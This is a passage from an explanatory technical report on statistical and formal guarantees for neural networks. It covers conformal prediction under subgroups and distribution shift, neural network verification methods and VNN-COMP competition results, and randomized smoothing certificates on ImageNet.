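Whether the set contains the whole answer is sometimes the wrong measure of success, because an outline that includes 99% of a tumour could still count as a miss. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, limits the expected value of any bounded loss that never increases as the set grows. For the tumour, the set is all the pixels the model scores above a cutoff, and the loss is the share of tumour pixels left out. To keep the expected loss at or below 10% with 1,000 calibration images, one picks a cutoff at which the average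 loss on those images is at most 9.91%. The margin allows for the new image, which might have the worst possible loss.

This is again an average over patients and calibration samples. A program that outlined nine tumours perfectly and missed the tenth completely would meet the 10% limit. Other methods, including Learn then Test and risk-controlling prediction sets, limit the chance that a particular calibration sample leaves the risk above the limit. As with ordinary coverage, this extra protection requires a more cautious threshold or more calibration data. Kladny and colleagues exempt these methods from their criticism. Learn then Test can also handle losses that sometimes rise as the set grows.

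### Groups of patients

Marginal coverage also averages over patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for only 45% of everyone else, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Coverage can be even more uneven when a disease is rare. If 5% of biopsies show cancer, a system whose sets contain only "no cancer" has 95% coverage overall but 0% among patients with cancer.

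A hospital can fix this for groups named in advance by calibrating separately in each one. For age groups, it sorts the calibration cases by age and computes a threshold for each group. The rank argument then applies within each group, because the cases within a group are still exchangeable. The groups can also be diagnoses. The hospital doesn't know a new patient's diagnosis, so the software tests each possible diagnosis against the threshold for that diagnosis. This guarantees 90% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who don't.

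Calibrating each class or group separately requires more data. If only five of the 99 calibration images show cancer, the rule calls for the sixth smallest cancer score, which doesn't exist, so every patient's set must include cancer. The guarantee still holds, but the sets can never rule cancer out. Even a larger sample can leave too few cases in each group when there are many groups. Five age bands, two sexes and two scanners make 20 groups, so 1,000 calibration cases spread evenly over them leave 50 in each. According to the table, each group has an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 is about 91%.

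Developers can also reduce uneven coverage by choosing a better score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, in which the score is the sum of the softmax outputs from the most likely tissue type down to the true one. Hard images then tend to get larger sets. This often helps in practice, but the only guarantee is still the marginal one.

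### Why individual coverage is out of reach

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every possible image, a property called conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014 that no method can achieve this for every distribution and still give useful answers. Like Barber's result on individual risks, this one applies when no exact image occurs twice.

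Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose some method did guarantee 90% coverage for every image. Take an image that looks perfectly normal, and the label "tumour". Imagine a second hospital that is just like the first, except that once in a billion cases this exact image turns up and the tissue is a tumour. Since "tumour" is always the right answer for this image at the second hospital, the method must include it in the image's prediction set with a probability of at least 90%. But 1,000 calibration cases from the second hospital have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the strange case. Without it, the two hospitals' data look the same, so the method must include "tumour" almost as often at the first hospital. We can make the strange case as rare as we like, so the probability at the first hospital must also be at least 90%.

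The same argument works for any image and any label. Each of the nine tissue types must therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the average set has at least 8.1 types. Listing all nine types for 90% of patients and none for the rest would do as well, without any model. For numerical predictions, the expected length of the interval is infinite. This is true even at hospitals where the images are easy, because the method must also be valid at hospitals where the images are unusual.

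A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups that nobody has thought of. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 99%. On average, at most 1% of all patients are then missed, which is at most 10% of any such group even if every missed patient belongs to it. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals are about 57% wider than with a 90% target. It is hard to do much better. A theorem in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that any method with this guarantee must, on average, give intervals at least nine tenths as long as the shortest 99% intervals that someone who knew the true distribution could build.

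Assuming that similar images carry similar risks avoids these limits, as it does for individual risks. A method can then learn from patients with similar images, and its coverage approaches 90% for each image as the data grow.

### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails if new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where 95% of patients are adults. If the threshold gives 99% coverage for infants and 81% for adults, overall coverage is 90% in the calibration data but only 82% in use.

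If the mix of scans has changed but the relationship between scan and disease has not, weighting the calibration cases restores the guarantee. Each case's weight is the frequency of its kind of scan among new patients divided by the frequency among calibration cases. If only the age mix has changed, an adult gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and an infant 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The new case's chance of being in each position, which was equal in the rank argument, is now proportional to the weight of the case there, so the threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

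Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration data, because the heavily weighted cases account for most of the total. The usual measure of the remaining information is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 500 infants and 500 adults, this comes to about 552, so the threshold from the hospital's 1,000 labeled scans is about as stable as one from 552 unweighted scans.

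The hospital must also know the weights. It can count infants and adults, but for a change in image quality it would have to estimate the weights from unlabeled scans, which makes the guarantee approximate. If the new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration data, there are no relevant cases to weight. A similar method, with weights that depend on the diagnosis, works when the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Neither method helps if doctors change the criteria for the diagnosis.

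Even when nobody can describe a change in advance, the loss of coverage has a limit. It depends on the distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Coverage can fall below the target by at most twice the weighted average distance between the calibration cases and the new case. If every calibration case is at a distance of 0.05, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to about 80%. Nobody knows these distances in practice, but the bound gives a reason to give recent cases more weight. One scheme that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reduces the weight by 1% for each step back in time. By the measure above, a record weighted this way never contains more information than about 199 equally weighted cases, however many years it covers.

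Online methods correct the threshold as results come in. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one of these, adaptive conformal prediction, to keep simulated robots within safe limits despite unpredictable disturbances. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value that changes after every prediction:

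α_next = α_now + η(α − e)

Here e is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and η controls how fast the method adapts. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and η = 0.05, each success raises the working value by 0.005, which makes the next set slightly smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.045, which makes the next set larger and cancels out nine successes.

Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantee as asymptotic, or about the long run, but the update rule also gives a limit for finite periods. Summing the updates shows that the actual miss rate over T predictions differs from α by the net change in the working value divided by ηT. The working value cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the set contains everything and at 1 it contains nothing. If the working value starts at 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions must be within two percentage points of the target.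 This requires no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability.

However, this guarantee is an average over time, and a system could meet it by listing all nine tissue types for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth. The method also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A robot can measure where it ended up after each move, but a pathology department may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. If it wrongly sends a patient home as healthy, the correction may come years later or not at all.

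## How is a property of a neural network proved, and for how large a network?

Formal verification uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network from the network's weights. It needs no patients, diagnoses or feedback. A successful proof is a deductive guarantee. For the tissue classifier, it can establish that the model would report cancer for every similar image, but not that the patient has cancer.

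### The verification problem

Every verification problem consists of a network f, a set S of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to either prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in S or find a counterexample, an x in S for which f(x) violates it.

The most common case is local robustness. Here S consists of all images whose colour values each differ by at most ε from those of a given image, and the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. A typical ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Softmax keeps the raw scores in the same order, so the verifier can leave it out and compare the raw scores. With nine tissue types, the verifier must show that the score for the predicted type stays above the other eight.

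Other requirements fit the same form. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can check one kind of fairness in credit decisions, namely that the prediction stays the same when an applicant's sensitive attribute changes. Here S can be a continuous range of applicants instead of a list of past ones.

A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels, so testing every combination of just the darkest and lightest permitted pixel values would require 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. Verifiers therefore reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

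A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and a complete verifier may take too long to be practical. Most tools used in practice therefore start with fast methods that are sound but incomplete, and use slower ones only where the fast ones fail.

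### A small proof by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 0.6 whenever x lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Since x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5. The second lies between 0 and 1. The largest difference these ranges allow is 1.5 − 0, so y is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

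The bound is loose because the two extremes cannot occur together. The first ReLU reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, where the second ReLU is 1, not 0. Interval calculations do not account for both units depending on the same x. In a deep network, this information is lost at every layer, and the ranges often become too wide to be useful.

Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. If the input z of a ReLU can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

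αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. For the first ReLU, l is −0.5 and u is 1.5, so it is at most 0.75(x + 1). The second is at least αx. Subtracting gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − αx

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range, either α at x = −1 or 1.5 − α at x = 1. With α = 0 the bound is 1.5, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 1. The best choice is α = 0.75, which makes the x terms cancel and gives a bound of 0.75.

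That is half the interval bound but still above 0.6, so we split the problem at x = 0. If x is between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is 0. The first ReLU's input now ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, so the upper line for that ReLU is 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and y = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the property. No smaller bound is possible, because y equals 0.5 at x = 0.

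Interval propagation also succeeds once the range is split, but it needs more pieces. The interval bound for a piece of width w between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + w, so the half of the range from 0 to 1 would need ten pieces instead of one.

If the target had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because the input x = 0.2 violates it. Verifiers usually look for such counterexamples first. The standard search changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the condition.

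### From two ReLUs to millions

The same steps work for large networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one of the leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, carries them out. To prove local robustness, it looks for a lower bound on the gap F(x) between the score of the predicted class and the score of another class. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, whichever keeps the inequality valid. What remains at the end is one linear function of the input values:

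F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

The minimum of such a function is easy to find, because it occurs where each input value with a positive coefficient is the lowest that S permits and each one with a negative coefficient is the highest. If this minimum is above zero, the predicted class scores higher than the other class for every image in S.

Weighted sums are linear, so they add no error. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout S also adds none, since it either outputs zero or passes its input through. All the error comes from ReLUs whose input can take both signs, which verification researchers call unstable. Each unstable ReLU has an adjustable slope α, and α,β-CROWN improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, a method much like the one used to train networks.

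If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, computes bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. This is called branch and bound. Li and colleagues note that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

If a network has only a handful of inputs, the verifier can split the range of an input, as in the example. Halving the range of every colour value in even a 32-by-32 photograph would give 2³⁰⁷² parts, so for images a verifier usually picks an unstable ReLU instead and treats positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. (The β in the verifier's name refers to the multipliers it uses to add these sign conditions to the linear bound.) Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is exactly linear on that part, and linear programming can settle the question. Branch and bound is therefore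 complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. But 50 unstable ReLUs allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of signs, so in practice the method succeeds only if it can discard large groups of combinations early.

Another family of methods works forwards through the network, computing the set of values that each layer can produce. NNV3 represents this set as a centre plus a combination of directions, with linear limits on how much of each direction is allowed. Applying a layer's weighted sums to such a set gives another set of the same form, with no approximation. An unstable ReLU splits the set in two, so the number of sets in an exact analysis can again grow exponentially. The verifier can avoid this by enclosing both pieces in one larger set, but the result is then less precise.

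The same representation can allow the weights to vary as well as the inputs. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They let every weight in one layer shift by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, about the rounding error from storing weights in 8 bits. Using NNV3, they proved that the classification would not change for 69 of 100 digits, compared with 13 using an earlier method. The answer for the other 31 is unknown because the enclosing sets were too loose.

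### Exact solvers

A verifier can give a general-purpose solver an exact description of the network instead of starting with loose bounds and tightening them. Guy Katz and colleagues moved toward this approach in 2017 with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and searches for values that describe a counterexample. At first, the values must satisfy only the linear constraints. If a pair of variables breaks the ReLU rule, Reluplex adjusts one of them, and it splits the problem into two cases only if the same pair keeps failing. If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

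Mixed-integer programming uses variables that must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output r, one writes

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

where δ must be 0 or 1. If δ is 1, these constraints force r to equal z. If δ is 0, they force r to be 0. A solver that maximises y under these constraints for the network above would return exactly 0.5. If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow everything between the ReLU and its upper line, and the answer goes back up to 0.75.

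Li and colleagues observe that exact solvers generally scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. But α,β-CROWN still uses one exact method, mixed-integer programming, on smaller networks. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU signs is impossible, it records the reason so that it can skip other combinations that the same reason rules out.

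### Why no method is fast on every network

Writing a logic puzzle as a network shows that verification is hard in a precise sense. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that any method that always found solutions quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

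Let each variable be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", add the unit

ReLU(C − A − B)

This is 1 if A and B are false and C is true, the only assignment that violates the clause. Otherwise it is 0. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it is 1 only if every clause holds.

But the inputs could also be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes all the clause units zero. To exclude fractions, a second output y₂ sums ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) over all the variables. This expression is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

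Suppose a verifier has to prove that no input between 0 and 1 gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A counterexample is also quick to check, by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, with a proof checked in Lean. A refutation would remove any lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis, but it would not affect the NP-completeness result.

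NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest whose test problems include 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Three verifiers solved all 100 problems, even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

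### Small networks: ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from which Albarghouthi takes the example of a rule about slow, distant aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and produces five outputs that score the possible turns. Researchers check ten properties, including that rule. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

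When Katz and colleagues first tried to solve these problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and three verifiers solved all 186, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

With so few inputs, a proof can cover a large part of the situations in which the network will operate. The competition's Cersyve problems cover every state within the limits of a simulated control system, where two to six numbers describe the state. The winning verifier proved six of the 12 and refuted the other six. Nobody can achieve such coverage for camera images, so proofs about image classifiers cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images.

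### What the competition measures

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. The time limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and each team chooses its tool's settings before the final problems become public. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and there is no penalty for running out of time. The points are then scaled so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

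Seven tools completed the 2025 contest. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. Across the main track's 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. That average hides large differences between benchmarks, as this selection from both tracks shows:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
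|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
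| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A problem counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or disproves it. On the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by finding a counterexample.

These shares also depend on how the problems were selected. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks leave out images that simple linear bounds could already verify, so the networks are easier to verify overall than the figures suggest. The practical value of a proof also depends on the size of the perturbation. The MetaRoom problems concern camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a proof that a classifier tolerates these is little evidence that it will work on a robot driving over a bumpy floor.

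The table gives α,β-CROWN's results even where another tool reported more. NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but 19 of these counted as wrong when Kaulen and colleagues allowed for tiny rounding differences. NNV also has a mode for large networks that samples inputs and applies conformal prediction. This mode gives a statistical guarantee, but the competition awards it the same points as a deductive proof. The organisers generally treat a claimed proof as correct unless someone produces a valid counterexample, so an error in a verifier can go unnoticed.

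### VGG-16 and the vision transformers

VGG-16, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. Some problems allowed changes to a single pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 colour values in the image. The benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes, which matters a great deal because smaller changes leave fewer ReLUs unstable. Seventeen proofs about selected photographs show that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not what share of photographs VGG-16 classifies robustly.

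The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN failed to solve 75 of 200 problems. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and vision transformers apply the same design to images. The two networks here have only two or three layers and classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, with accuracies of about 60% and 62%. Every colour value could change by 1/255, the smallest step on the usual scale, and the time limit was 100 seconds. Before the contest, the benchmark's developers had removed every image for which they found a counterexample. No counterexample turned up later either, so the properties may well be true for most of the 75 unsolved images.

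The main difficulty is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. A ReLU has two cases, each exactly linear, but attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the image and applies softmax to the products. Splitting the ranges of these quantities makes the linear bounds tighter but never exact.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters if few inputs vary or the changes are very small. The image generators in another benchmark, for example, have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Yet even the best tools can fail on a network with 70,000 parameters if it contains attention.

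None of the 2025 benchmarks requires a proof about a language model. The closest is safeNLP, which has two safety-related tasks. One is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. The developers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the results. α,β-CROWN proved that the small network classifies every point correctly in 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

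These proofs start from the box, so they cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The Attestable system can prove that a language model with 31 billion parameters produced a given output. That model is about 400,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers, but Attestable's proof only has to follow one computation, while a proof of robustness has to cover infinitely many.

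### The 2026 results

The main track of VNN-COMP grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. On CIFAR-100 it solved 160 of 200, up from 129 the year before. The comparison is only approximate, because some problems change from year to year.

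The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and came within 3% of the winner's score. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so programming agents may make such tools much more widely available, although the underlying problem is still as hard.

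SuperSimple, another entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. This deliberately basic verifier searches for counterexamples, computes linear bounds and then stops without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 139. It came much closer to the winner in finding counterexamples, with 1,007 against 1,182. A single input that violates a property is enough to refute it, and a simple search often finds one, whereas a proof must cover every input that remains.

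### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The earlier example, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), has the same value for every x as

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5))

For this version, interval propagation is enough. The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5, so the input of the outer one lies between −1 and 0.5, and the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. This proves that y is at most 0.5 without linear bounds or splitting. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark instead makes verification harder, by rewriting networks as equivalent ones with more unstable ReLUs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 problems.

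Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make verification easier. The simplest form computes interval bounds for each training image and its permitted changes. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for the worst outputs within those bounds, instead of the loss for the image itself. This produces networks with tight bounds and few unstable ReLUs. But interval bounds overestimate how much the outputs can change, so the training also suppresses useful, harmless responses, which lowers accuracy. A newer method, MTL-IBP, reduces this problem by combining the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples found by a search.

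Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, all with the same seven-layer design in a standard or a wide version. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and permitted change | Version | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
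|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Making these networks verifiable greatly reduces their accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers are right on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images, while the most accurate verifiable network here reaches 85%. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard to see, a verifier can give a guarantee for barely a third of the images.

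The first two rows also show that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If both networks were robust on all their unsettled images, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but finding out would require a faster verifier or a longer time limit. Across all six networks, the verifier left 2,994 images unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, a total of almost 35 days of computing time.

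CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64. Networks usually process full ImageNet images at about 224 by 224 and classify them into 1,000 categories. At that scale, linear bounds are usually too loose to certify many images, and splitting takes too long. Most published certified accuracies for ImageNet therefore come from randomised smoothing, which uses random sampling instead of analysing every similar image and has a small chance of error.

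## Can random sampling certify the answer for one input?

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a majority vote. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far anyone can alter the image before the majority over all possible noise can change. The proof uses only the votes, so it holds for a network of any size.

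### From votes to a radius

The noise is normally distributed and independent for every colour value, with a standard deviation σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typical choices are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g gives the class that f is most likely to report for a noisy copy. When f reports this class with probability p, g gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

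R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 allows one colour value to change from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values to change by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps each.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the tissue classifier reports cancer for 98.9% of the noisy copies. If someone alters the image, the noisy copies all move with it. The vote for cancer falls most if the images that f labels differently are exactly those beyond a flat boundary that lies straight ahead, at right angles to the move. In this worst case, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 2.29 standard deviations from the original image. A move of 1 is two standard deviations, which leaves the boundary 0.29 standard deviations away and 61% of the copies on the cancer side. The vote is tied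 only after a move of 2.29 × 0.5, or about 1.15. A real network's vote for cancer can't fall further than this for a move of the same size, whatever its weights. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody who knows only p can certify a larger radius.

Since nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, the software estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
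2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. (The first 100 may have favoured it by luck.)
3. Compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

This one-sided version of the bound counts all the other votes as if they went to a single class, so it cannot certify a class with 45% of the votes even if the runner-up has only 20%.

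If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is the value at which this would happen with probability 0.001. That value is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius possible with 100,000 copies, even if f gives the same answer everywhere.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
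| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. If the model classifies 1,000 of the 100,000 copies differently from the rest, the radius drops from 3.8σ to 2.3σ.

### What the certificate covers

Like a verifier's proof, a smoothing certificate concerns one image and requires no assumptions about patients, but it can be wrong. At an error probability of 0.001, a hospital that certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates. The error probability comes from noise that the software generates, so developers can ensure that the draws are independent. They have much less control over which patients end up in a test set.

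The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, which may still change its answer after a tiny alteration. The hospital therefore has to use the vote for its diagnoses. This can take fewer copies than a certificate does, but with fewer copies the software abstains more often when the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies, and the software abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot reverse the true majority, but can push it so close to a tie that the software abstains and a pathologist has to read the slide.

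### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing works only if the original classifier can recognise images under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It uses existing networks for both steps, with no further training. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to do both jobs in one pass. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image.

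The table gives each system's accuracy on unaltered images and its certified accuracy at four distances:

| System | Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

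The first three rows use the best noise level for each column, so no single system achieves all the figures in any of them. The figures in the last row all come from one system. Lei and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about four percentage points. At the two shorter distances the 2022 method is still ahead, partly because it used a very accurate classifier. When Lei and colleagues tested that method with a smaller classifier, its certified accuracy fell to 61.0% at a distance of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.

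Smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of images without smoothing. Accuracy fell to 82.8% in the smoothed version that did best at a distance of 0.5, and to 60.0% in the version with enough noise to certify a distance of 2. Less noise would have preserved more accuracy, but with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, no image can get a certified radius above 0.8.

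Choosing a separate noise level for each image eases this conflict, but it normally invalidates the proof, because a slightly altered image might get a different level. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities are added together. On small photographs, their method took about 60% more computing time than ordinary smoothing.

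*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks the regions of images assigned to a class, which causes some classes to lose more accuracy than others.

### The price of a certificate

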